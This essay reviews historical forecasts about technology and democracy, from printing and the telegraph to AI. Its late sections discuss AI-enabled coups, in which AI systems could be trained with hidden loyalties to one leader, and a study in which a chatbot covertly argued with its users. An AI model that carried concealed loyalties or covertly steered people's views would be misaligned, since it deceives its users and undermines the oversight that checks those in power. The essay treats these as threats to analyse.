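| Printing spread religious dissent | Cities with several competing printers | Cities where one firm had a monopoly |
| Broadcast news cost the ruling party votes | Russia in 1999, through a channel the government did not control | Germany in early 1933, when the government controlled the radio and gained votes |
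| Mobile internet lowered confidence in government | Countries with corruption to expose and an uncensored internet | Countries that censored the internet, and the least corrupt countries, where confidence rose |
| Mobile phones increased protest | Parts of Africa in an economic downturn | The same areas when the economy was doing better |
| Police technology reduced unrest | Chinese prefectures whose police had bought facial recognition | Prefectures that had bought only cameras |

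In most cases, the result depended on who controlled the channel or on what people already had reason to be angry about. Father Coughlin's broadcasts and the spread of 3G each moved votes by a few percentage points. Shifts of that size change the winner of many elections, but they rarely determine whether a country keeps holding them.

Optimists were also right that new technologies could bring benefits without a change of regime. American counties with more radios received more relief money, and online anger over a young man's death in custody led China to abolish a form of detention. Condorcet's claim that the press could spread its work from a single free corner of the earth held up fairly well for science. Pessimists were right that a medium with one speaker and millions of listeners suits a dictator who can choose the speaker. They were also right that machines could learn to change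 people's political opinions.

The forecasters who did best stated in advance what their predictions depended on. In 1983, Pool wrote that the political effect of small computers would depend on law and policy. Diamond wrote that a breakthrough in Malaysia would depend on the opposition and on the government's mistakes.

These forecasts were safer partly because they predicted less. Pool did not say in 1983 which laws China would adopt, but his readers would have known to watch the licensing rules, which turned out to be more informative than the number of computers.

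### Carey and Quirk, Winner and Wu

Scholars noticed long ago that these predictions keep returning. The American communication scholars Carey and Quirk (1970) argued in *The Mythos of the Electronic Revolution*, written at the height of McLuhan's fame, that his admirers expected electronics to disperse power, revive communities and renew democracy, much as earlier writers had expected of steam and then of electricity. They called this way of talking the "rhetoric of the electrical sublime". They thought people paid little attention to the institutions that would run the machines because they believed the benefits were built into the machines themselves.

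Mumford and others had hoped electric power would scatter industry among small towns, because wires could carry it anywhere. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, presented its dams as a form of grassroots democracy. But within a decade or so, much of its electricity was going to the secret plants at Oak Ridge that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb.

In *The Invention of Communication*, Mattelart (1996) found the same almost religious language in nineteenth-century writing about steam and electricity and in later policies for information technology. An article in *Communications of the ACM* traces how writers for decades followed Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949) in presenting the computer as a revolution about to happen. Predictions of a revolution that is always about to happen can't be checked against results, and when one technology disappoints, people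 can transfer their hopes to the next.

Carey and Quirk explain well why people keep making the same promises, but their argument does not show that any particular promise is false. Anyone who dismissed all such promises as myths would have missed that mobile phones increased protest in Africa.

Winner criticized this reasoning in more detail in his essay on "mythinformation", his name for the belief that computers would by themselves make society better and more democratic. He thought its believers assumed that people lack information, that information is knowledge, that knowledge is power, and that wider access to information therefore makes a society more equal. Later experiments support his doubts about the first assumption. The Beijing students whom Chen and Yang studied lacked interest in uncensored news more than access to it. The last assumptions fail where people know plenty about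 their rulers but cannot vote them out.

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Tim Wu described a cycle in the ownership of American information industries. Hobbyists and small firms start an industry that almost anyone can enter, and then one company or a small group gains control and closes it. Telephones, radio and film all went through this cycle. Wu used the term "Kronos effect" for a dominant company's efforts to buy, copy or suppress whatever might replace it, after the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. David Sarnoff began as an idealist about radio, but as head of the Radio Corporation of America he used its power against FM, a better kind of radio that threatened its business.

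Wu's cycle explains why the politics of a medium's first years often don't last. It also suggests that ownership matters to democracy even if the owners have no political aims, because a closed industry is cheaper for a government to capture. Montesinos could silence Peruvian television because he had to bribe only a handful of channels, and he could not have done the same with thousands of independent broadcasters.

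The cycle does not always hold, though. English printing went the other way, from a guild monopoly under royal censorship to open competition after 1695. A country can also remain democratic with a closed industry, as the United States did in the 1930s, when two networks dominated radio.

### Whether people remember only the failures

The ten predictions in the first table are famous, some of them because they look foolish now. A prediction in 1995 that email would help local charities recruit volunteers would probably have been right, but people rarely quote predictions like that.

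If later writers remember bold predictions more often than cautious ones, they can greatly underestimate how often predictions came true. Suppose people make 100 predictions, 80 cautious and 20 bold. Sixty of the cautious ones and four of the bold ones come true, so 64 percent are right. If later writers remember every bold prediction but only a tenth of the cautious ones, they will count 28 predictions and find 10 correct, or 36 percent.

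The best source for avoiding cherry-picked predictions is Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, which holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Researchers spent a month identifying 200 prominent internet figures and eight months searching books, newspapers and periodicals for predictions by them and others. They included every prediction they found, whether or not it seemed likely to come true. Elon University warns that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are slightly overrepresented because they wrote whole books of predictions. The collection also leaves out people whose predictions never appeared in print.

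The database's compilers thought it was too soon to judge most of the predictions, so they did not mark them right or wrong, and the database gives no success rate. Someone could now draw a random sample of its political predictions and have judges score them without knowing who made them. This would be much better evidence than a list of famous predictions. New Statesman (2016) published a list of bad internet predictions and sent readers to the database to find more odd ones.

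*Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) revisited eight topics on which Elon University and the Pew Research Center had asked experts, between 2005 and 2011, to predict the world of 2020. Many of the forecasts were accurate. For example, most respondents doubted that English would displace other languages online, and most expected cheap mobile connections almost everywhere.

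The experts did less well on institutions. Seventy-two percent expected the internet to make governments, businesses and other organizations significantly more efficient and responsive by 2020, but Stephen Downes, one of them, later said he was surprised by how slowly this had happened. Fifty-one percent expected technology firms to protect users from government interference, yet in many countries the firms have helped governments watch and censor people. But 56 percent doubted that the internet would greatly increase social tolerance, and few people would now call that too pessimistic.

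Vogels and colleagues chose the eight topics after the fact, and the people who answered were not a random sample of experts, so these results don't give a reliable success rate either. They do suggest that the experts predicted how technology would spread better than how powerful institutions would respond to it.

The objection therefore weakens any claim about how often such predictions fail. It does less damage to the explanation of why they fail, since researchers did not choose to study the German radio handover or the spread of 3G because somebody had made a foolish prediction about them. Selective memory can also make forecasters look better than they were. People still quote Reagan on the microchip because the Berlin Wall opened five months later, and they would probably have forgotten the remark if it had not.

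### A check on the telegraph

The error patterns above come from the cases they explain, so they would fit those cases even if they applied nowhere else. The telegraph is a better test because it was not one of those cases.

In 1795 the mathematician Alexandre-Théophile Vandermonde told trainee teachers in Paris that the telegraph could make democracy possible in a large nation (lectures published in Nordman 1994, *L'École normale de l'An III*). He meant the optical telegraph built by the French inventor Claude Chappe, whose first line, from Paris to Lille, had opened the year before. Operators in towers about 10 kilometers apart moved large wooden arms into coded positions, which the next operator read through a telescope. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had thought democracy impossible in a large nation because its citizens could not gather in one square to deliberate, as those of an ancient city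 did. Vandermonde replied that Rousseau could not have foreseen the telegraph.

The optical telegraph could not have carried a national debate. According to *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field 1994), the first code was so slow that the Lille line typically managed two or three messages a day. A later codebook had 92 pages of 92 phrases each, so an operator could send any of 8,464 phrases with two signals, one for the page and one for the line. This was much faster, but people needed the codebook to read the messages, and the government kept it secret even from the operators.

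The government had explained what it wanted from the telegraph before Vandermonde spoke. In August 1794 Bertrand Barère, a leading revolutionary, told the National Convention that rapid messages would strengthen the unity of the republic. He thought their greatest advantage was that the purpose of a message "shall only be known to certain individuals" (translation quoted in Wertheimer's *The Telegraphed Republic*). After Napoleon seized power in 1799, he announced in his first telegraph message that Paris was quiet and its good citizens were content.

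By the 1840s France's optical telegraph network had more than 530 stations. It operated until 1855 and served two republics, two emperors and three kings. The government allowed only limited private traffic, beginning in the 1820s, according to the Engineering and Technology History Wiki's *Telegraph* (2026). An 1837 law made sending signals without permission a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. France opened its electric telegraph to the public in 1851, but senders had to prove who they were, and officials could refuse a message in the interest of public order. That December the elected president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, overthrew the republic, and his government telegraphed its orders to officials across the country.

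In the United States, Samuel Morse also wanted the government to own the telegraph. Congress paid for an experimental electric line between Washington and Baltimore, which opened in 1844. It refused to extend the line, and private investors took over. By 1851 there were 75 telegraph companies, according to the *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, and competition on busy routes cut prices sharply.

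*The Electric Telegraph, News Coverage, and Political Participation* (Wang 2025) measured how new telegraph lines affected elections. Only big-city daily newspapers could afford telegraphed news, but small weeklies received the dailies free by post and copied from them. A town could therefore get fresher news because a line had reached a city a hundred miles away. Fayette, Missouri, had no telegraph in these years, but after the line reached St. Louis, news from Washington appeared in Fayette's paper ten days sooner.

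For each county, Wang measured the distance to the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph link to Washington. He then compared changes in turnout between 1840 and 1852 among counties in the same state. Reducing the distance by about 260 miles raised turnout in presidential elections by about 3.2 percentage points. Counties that later gained the most access did not have a different turnout trend before 1844, which makes it less likely that the lines followed growing political interest. The effect was larger in counties that already had a newspaper. The weeklies also began to print more about Congress, the presidency and the conflict over slavery.

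Neither party gained at the other's expense, and Wang found no change in how congressmen voted. The evidence for House elections is weaker, because Wang found a significant effect on turnout, similar to the one in presidential elections, only after dropping counties where a party had run for president but not for the House. Still, the telegraph raised turnout, while American television later lowered it. One likely reason for the difference is that the telegraph supplied newspapers with news but did not give readers a new form of entertainment that competed with it.

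Higher turnout did not make the United States a different kind of regime. Nearly all white men could already vote by 1840, before the telegraph, which also shows that a large country could hold mass elections without the telegraph. Women and enslaved people still could not vote in 1852, and a civil war over slavery began nine years later.

Wu's cycle fits the American case but not the French one, where the network began closed and opened slightly. By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its main American rivals. Revolutions in Communication (2023) describes how it then formed a joint monopoly with the Associated Press news agency, which shaped the economics of publishing. Wu recounts that in the disputed presidential election of 1876, the agency's coverage favored the Republican Rutherford Hayes, who won by one electoral vote, and Western Union let Hayes's allies see Democrats' telegrams.

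Vandermonde made several of the usual mistakes. He gave no date, did not consider who would own the telegraph towers, and inferred a form of government directly from faster messages. He avoided another usual mistake, judging a technology by its first users, but his forecast would have been better if he had paid more attention to them, because they were generals and ministers. Early users mislead forecasters mainly when a technology starts outside the government's control.

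## Which past cases should guide predictions about AI

Vandermonde compared the telegraph to the public square of an ancient city, and the comparison misled him. Anyone predicting the political effects of AI also has to choose a comparison, and that choice can determine the forecast before they have looked at what AI does.

| If AI is mostly like | Past cases | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A communication medium | Printing, the telegraph, radio, television, computers, the internet, social media | Effects that depend on who controls it |
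| A substitute for soldiers and workers | Muskets, railways, guided missiles, oil wealth | Danger for democracy if rulers stop needing ordinary people |
| One more upheaval for democracies to survive | States, ancient and modern | Democracy is rare over thousands of years, but old democracies seldom fall in any one decade |
| An expensive kind of computer | Mainframes and personal computers | Control can spread within a couple of decades, with no fixed political result |

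### Seven communication media

All seven media in the table drew confident predictions, and none pushed regimes in one direction wherever it spread. A formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate of the probability that the next medium will do so. It assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely before anyone has seen a case, and it divides the number of successes plus one by the number of cases plus two. With no successes in seven cases, the estimate is 1 in 9, or about 11 percent.

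None of the seven past media pushed regimes in the same direction everywhere, but seven cases is a small sample. If 35 percent of all new media did push regimes one way everywhere, the chance of seeing seven in a row that didn't would be 0.65^7, or about 5 percent. This makes 35 percent the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that most new media have a built-in political direction, but it can't rule out that one in four does.

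Even this overstates the evidence, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. Social media runs on the internet, which runs on computers. In the United States, the same companies ran the radio and then the television networks, under the same licensing law. Counting broadcasting as one case and networked computing as another leaves only four cases. Laplace's formula then gives 1 in 6, and the upper bound rises to 53 percent. The list is also somewhat arbitrary. Adding film, the telephone and the cassette to the original list would lower the estimate to 1 in 12, since none of them had a one-way effect either.

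The figure of 1 in 9 applies only to inherent claims, like the one Plattes made about printing. A medium could still push most countries in one direction, as mobile internet did when it reduced confidence in governments on average. Past media are more useful for predicting such conditional effects, because researchers have measured what the effects depended on. They can therefore inform forecasts about chatbots as a source of news or about AI-written propaganda. But they are poor evidence about machines that might guard a palace or harvest wheat, since no printing press or television could do either.

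### Weapons, soldiers and workers

Two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Orwell, in *You and the Atom Bomb*, proposed a rule about weapons. When the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, despotism tends to follow, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. He called tanks, battleships and bombers "inherently tyrannical weapons" and put muskets, rifles and hand grenades on the democratic side. A flintlock musket was good enough to win battles and simple enough to make almost anywhere, which he thought had made the American and French revolutions possible. Only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb, so he feared that it would leave the exploited with no power to revolt. (In the same essay he pointed out that people had once expected radio to promote international understanding.)

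Some of this came true. The great powers have not used the bomb on each other, as he expected, and Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956. But most European colonies won independence within thirty years of the essay, and the United States withdrew from Vietnam and the Soviet Union from Afghanistan, although both had thousands of nuclear weapons. Cheap weapons have also been an unreliable protection. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports little correlation across countries between having a heavily armed population and being a democracy. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed the help of NATO aircraft to remove Muammar Gaddafi.

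A more promising version of the argument is that a ruler who needs millions of men to fight may have to give them something in return, such as the vote. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2012) studies what made such armies possible, using the army sizes of thirteen great powers in the years they were at war between 1600 and 2000. Before the railway, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Each extra thousand kilometers of railway went with about 44,000 more troops. After 1970, when accurate long-range missiles began to make huge armies less useful, the share of their populations that the great powers mobilized was about 2 percentage points lower. The railway estimate is more reliable than the missile one, though leaving out both world wars changes the results noticeably.

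Onorato and colleagues studied what determines the size of armies, and only part of their evidence concerns democracy. Democracies did not field larger armies than other great powers, but they mobilized a share of their population that was a little over 1 percentage point larger. That fits the idea of a bargain, although governments with popular consent might simply find it easier to recruit. Many countries extended the vote during or just after major wars, as Britain did in 1918. But the bargain need not involve elections. China's communists raised a mass army in the 1940s while taking land from landlords, which made their soldiers more equal without giving them a choice of government. Dictators such as Hitler and Stalin also raised enormous armies.

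The soldier theory fits poorly with what happened after mass armies declined. If democracy depended on rulers' need for soldiers, it should have weakened once they needed fewer. Instead, the number of democracies has more than doubled in the past fifty years. Democracy has declined over the past two decades, but that came much later, and blaming it on the end of mass armies means assuming a delay whose length the theory doesn't specify.

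Rulers went on needing workers, however. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued since 2000 that elites give people the vote when they fear revolution and can't make any other promise believable. A king who lowers taxes to calm a crowd can raise them once the crowd has gone home, but taking away the vote is much harder. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced Britain's electoral reform of the 1830s, he reportedly said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

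Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, uses this theory to explain why democracy spread with industry. Voters can divide a landlord's estate without ruining it, but a car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gain from schools that train their workers. They therefore have less to fear from voters than landlords did. They also have more to lose from strikes and riots, which stop production across a whole supply chain.

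A good deal of evidence contradicts this as a general account. According to *Democracy by Mistake*, most democratizations followed rulers' blunders rather than calculated concessions. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause, partly because armed populations are not more democratic. That objection is weaker, since the elites in the theory fear crowds and strikes, which don't need guns.

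Some of the same logic applies to societies long before industry. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), the political scientist David Stasavage, one of the three who studied mass armies, argued that many early societies made rulers share power through councils. These councils tended to die out as societies grew, as people found it harder to move away, and as rulers found new ways to monitor what their subjects produced. A ruler who can't tell how much grain a village has must ask the villagers. On this view, what matters about a technology is whether it lets rulers do without people's cooperation or information.

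Oil is the closest modern test, because a government that lives on oil income needs its citizens' work and taxes less. The Gulf monarchies are rich and remain autocracies. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over time, found in 2011 that growing oil income did not generally make countries less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil may therefore do more to keep dictatorships in place than to destroy democracies. If AI has a similar effect, people in today's dictatorships would have the most to lose.

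### Garfinkel's thousand-year forecast

Garfinkel also considers democracy's record without any theory of what causes it. For most of the history of states, hardly anyone lived in a country where most adults could vote in fair elections, and democracy's spread over the past two centuries may be only temporary. He then considers a scenario where machines can do all the work. Strikes and conscription would no longer give ordinary people any leverage, and many of them might live on welfare payments, so elites would have more to fear from voters and less to gain from them.

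He put the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now at about 80 percent, provided that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He later lowered this to 65 percent. He was more hopeful about the near future, giving a 70 percent chance that the average country would score higher in 2050 than in 2021 on Polity, another index of democracy. This forecast has a date and a measure, so it can be proved wrong. The declines that V-Dem and Freedom House have recorded since 2021 are early evidence against it, though 2050 is still 24 years away.

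Readers suggested other reference classes. One proposed checking how many social trends that had lasted two centuries went on to last much longer, which nobody seems to have done. Another pointed out that if hunter-gatherer bands count, people made decisions in fairly equal groups for most of human existence and autocracy is the exception, though archaeologists now dispute how equal those bands were. Counting only industrial states would be just as reasonable, and democracy looks much more normal among them. Garfinkel's starting point and these alternatives are all defensible, but they support opposite predictions.

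Other readers objected that established democracies are hard to overturn. An online analysis, *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, finds that about a quarter of new democracies became dictatorships within ten years, while every democracy that reached the age of fifty was still a democracy ten years later. India might be an exception, since V-Dem now classes it as an electoral autocracy, but that depends on whether its age as a democracy is counted from before or after its emergency rule of 1975 to 1977. The analysis also argues against treating each year in each country as independent evidence, since democracies often fail in clusters. Counting the internet and social media as separate cases raises the same problem.

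It is less clear how often democracies survive once they start to decline. According to *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), more of these declines have ended in survival than in breakdown, but von Knebel cites a 2021 study which found that only a fifth of declining democracies escaped breakdown. The two studies probably use different definitions of when a decline begins. A count that starts only after severe damage will show a lower survival rate than one that includes every attack on a court or newspaper.

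Garfinkel replied that the stability of old democracies probably wouldn't last for centuries if the conditions that produced democracy disappeared. He may be right, but then their record can't help us predict how they would fare under full automation, which none of them has experienced. Their record is useful for predicting the next ten or twenty years, and it suggests they will probably survive that period.

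### Mainframes and personal computers

In the 1960s computers were large, expensive machines owned by corporations, universities and the government, and many people on the American left saw them as instruments of the military. Some hobbyists in California thought that small, cheap machines could instead spread power, and their work led to the Apple II of 1977 and the personal computer. *All Watched Over* (Barak 2026), by a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety, compares today's AI systems to the computers of the 1960s. Barak notes that AI systems are expensive, that armed forces increasingly use them, and that many people fear them.

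Unlike small computers, AI systems are moving into ever larger data centers, because developers make them more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity. Barak worries that power will by default end up with a few companies, with governments or with the AI itself. He does not think this is inevitable, because laws and institutions can trade some efficiency for a wider distribution of power. Pool made a similar argument about small computers in 1983.

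The history of computers supports Barak on one point. The industry's structure changed within about fifteen years, so the concentration of AI in 2026 is weak evidence about its concentration in 2040. But the personal computer did not determine countries' forms of government. China remained autocratic even after it had hundreds of millions of them.

AI also fits neither kind of computer well, because it is very expensive to train and cheap to copy. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. In Orwell's terms, training the best model is like building a battleship, while running a published one is more like owning a rifle. But a dissident with a laptop might run one copy of a model, while a government with a data center can run a million, so cheap access helps most with tasks where one copy is enough, such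 as translating a banned article.

### Predictions that AI will inform or mislead citizens

In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) makes the hopeful case that citizens could have AI agents check whether politicians' statements fit the evidence and match their earlier ones, which would give politicians less reason to make dubious claims. In an experiment Page cites, about 3,000 people investigated political questions, and those who used AI became better at telling true information from false. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Rosie, software that flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

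Unlike most of his predecessors, Page attaches conditions to his forecast. AI agents must serve their users, and competition and transparency must stop AI companies from slanting the answers. But like the older forecasts, his assumes that people will look for information. The people in the experiment gained about as much from ordinary internet searches as from AI. Citizens have been able to search the internet for 25 years, and many don't bother, like the Beijing students who had free access to foreign news. Rosie is a better guide because a few activists can run it on everyone's behalf. Even then, exposing a politician works only if voters or courts can do something about it.

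*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes AI's effects on what citizens know, on how elections and governments run, and on democracy's foundations, such as who holds power. It describes a trial in which AI suggested politer wording to Americans arguing online about gun control. People accepted the wording about two-thirds of the time, and both sides then had a better opinion of the conversation. An effect like this could make a democracy more pleasant to live in without making it more secure.

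*Is AI Good for Democracy?* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes an arms race in which citizens and officials adapt to each other. In 2017 American broadband companies secretly arranged millions of fake public comments against internet regulation, and a 19-year-old student sent in millions supporting it. By one 2025 estimate, people were using AI to write a fifth of the comments sent to the US consumer finance regulator. Officials now use AI to read and answer such messages. Schneier and Sanders expect any advantage to be temporary, while the companies that sell the AI profit whoever is ahead.

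Their argument works best where both sides can keep competing. After the German election of March 1933, the Nazis' opponents never got another fair chance. A party that wins one election with better AI could likewise use its victory to take over the courts and the regulators. In China, where the state decides what chatbots may say, citizens don't have equal access to begin with. So the advantage is temporary only if something else, such as an independent court, protects the other side's ability to compete.

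### Predictions that rulers will need fewer people

Von Knebel describes two ways automation could end democracy. In the economic one, machines replace workers, wealth becomes concentrated, and elites see voters as a burden with no benefit. In the military one, automated weapons replace soldiers and make revolts easier to suppress. Von Knebel admits that modern democracy is too young to provide much data. The paper's forecast depends heavily on each of its arguments about what once helped democracy, which is a weakness because the evidence for several of them is thin and the decline of mass armies counts against the one about soldiers.

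In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei makes a similar claim with more urgency. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote the 2026 essay as a sequel to a much more hopeful one from 2024. He lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning as uses of AI that may "structurally tend to favor autocracies". Dictators now need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. He argues that AI could remove that limit. He also worries about democratic governments, because tools that need few operators could get around the usual safeguards against turning an army on its own citizens.

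Amodei's essay has some strengths compared with earlier forecasts. He says who might misuse AI, including companies like his own, and considers what the other side might do. He thinks defenses will work only for those who have comparable AI. He says AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could arrive within a year or two, but he sets no date or measure for its effect on regimes. His fear that AI could brainwash most people goes far beyond the evidence, since a chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks barely changed their views. He also has an interest in the outcome, as Sarnoff did. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, where some of his competitors are, and to supply AI to democratic governments, which are his customers.

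In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues (2025) make the narrower claim that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects the most likely plotters. They are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Someone could make a whole AI workforce loyal to one leader, hide loyalties inside it, or keep the strongest systems for a few people. This claim is easier to test than a general one about autocracy because a coup happens at a specific time, though a prevented coup would look much like one that nobody planned.

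In many of the revolts of the past fifty years, from Iran in 1979 to Tunisia in 2011, the outcome depended on whether soldiers obeyed. None of the seven earlier media changed this. Rulers could send an order to shoot by radio, for example, but they still needed a soldier to carry it out. AI might be able to shoot in the soldier's place. The table shows what rulers need people for and how much of it AI could take over by late 2026.

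| Need | When people refused or fell short | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Troops would not storm the Russian parliament in 1991, and Bangladesh's army would not enforce a curfew in 2024 | Help to guide weapons and find targets, while people still operate, arm and repair them |
| Watching | East Germany needed about one secret police employee or informant for every 60 people | Search messages and recognize faces on a huge scale, with errors |
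| Administration | Officials in Wuhan did not enter data on a new disease | Much of the paperwork and programming |
| Production | Iranian oil workers went on strike before the Shah fell | Much office work, but little physical work |

The East German figure comes from Page, whose pessimistic scenario has an AI agent watching each citizen. Surveillance is the closest of the four to reality. Police in China have already used facial recognition to reduce unrest, though officers still have to make the arrests. Programming is also far along. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products. Replacing soldiers is much further off. Amodei noted that the drones in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous, and people still have to build, move and recharge them. People also still do most of the world's work, and their wages make up more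 than half of national income in most rich countries.

But a ruler might not have to replace everyone. Suppose a president gives an illegal order that needs five commanders to obey, and each is 80 percent likely to do so. The chance that all five obey is about 33 percent. If AI reduces the number of commanders needed to two, the chance rises to 64 percent. Real commanders watch each other, so one refusal can lead to others, but this is also less likely with fewer commanders. Davidson and colleagues are therefore right to worry long before automation is complete.

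Rulers would also depend on new people, including the engineers who maintain the AI and the foreign companies that make its chips. Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, and threats might work less well on it than on a frightened conscript. But whoever controls the training could remove this safeguard, so it would be only as good as the checks on those people. Those checks would depend on law and institutions, as they did with radio.

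So the right comparison for a claim depends on what it says AI will do. A claim that chatbots will mislead voters should start from the media's record of 1 in 9. That record is no reason to dismiss a claim that AI will replace soldiers, because none of the media did that. No past case closely matches the replacement of soldiers. The nearest ones, mass armies and oil, suggest that old democracies can survive when their governments need people less, but in neither case did governments lose their need for both soldiers and workers at once.

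### Questions for anyone making a claim about AI and democracy

- Which way will AI push, in which countries, by what date, and on what measure?
- Would it do so whoever controlled it? If not, what are the conditions, and did the forecaster state them before knowing the outcome?
- Who controls the models, the chips and the data centers now, and who could take them over after an election or a coup?
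- What will the people who stand to lose do about it, and can they get similar AI?
- Does the claim concern opinions, votes, protests or the regime itself? If it concerns the regime, what has to happen in between, and how likely is each step?
- Whose cooperation would rulers no longer need, and what happened in the past when those people refused to give it?
- Can AI do this today? If not, what is still missing?
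- Which past cases did the forecaster count as similar, and would another reasonable list give a different answer?
- What would probably have happened without AI?
- What would the forecaster accept as evidence of having been wrong?
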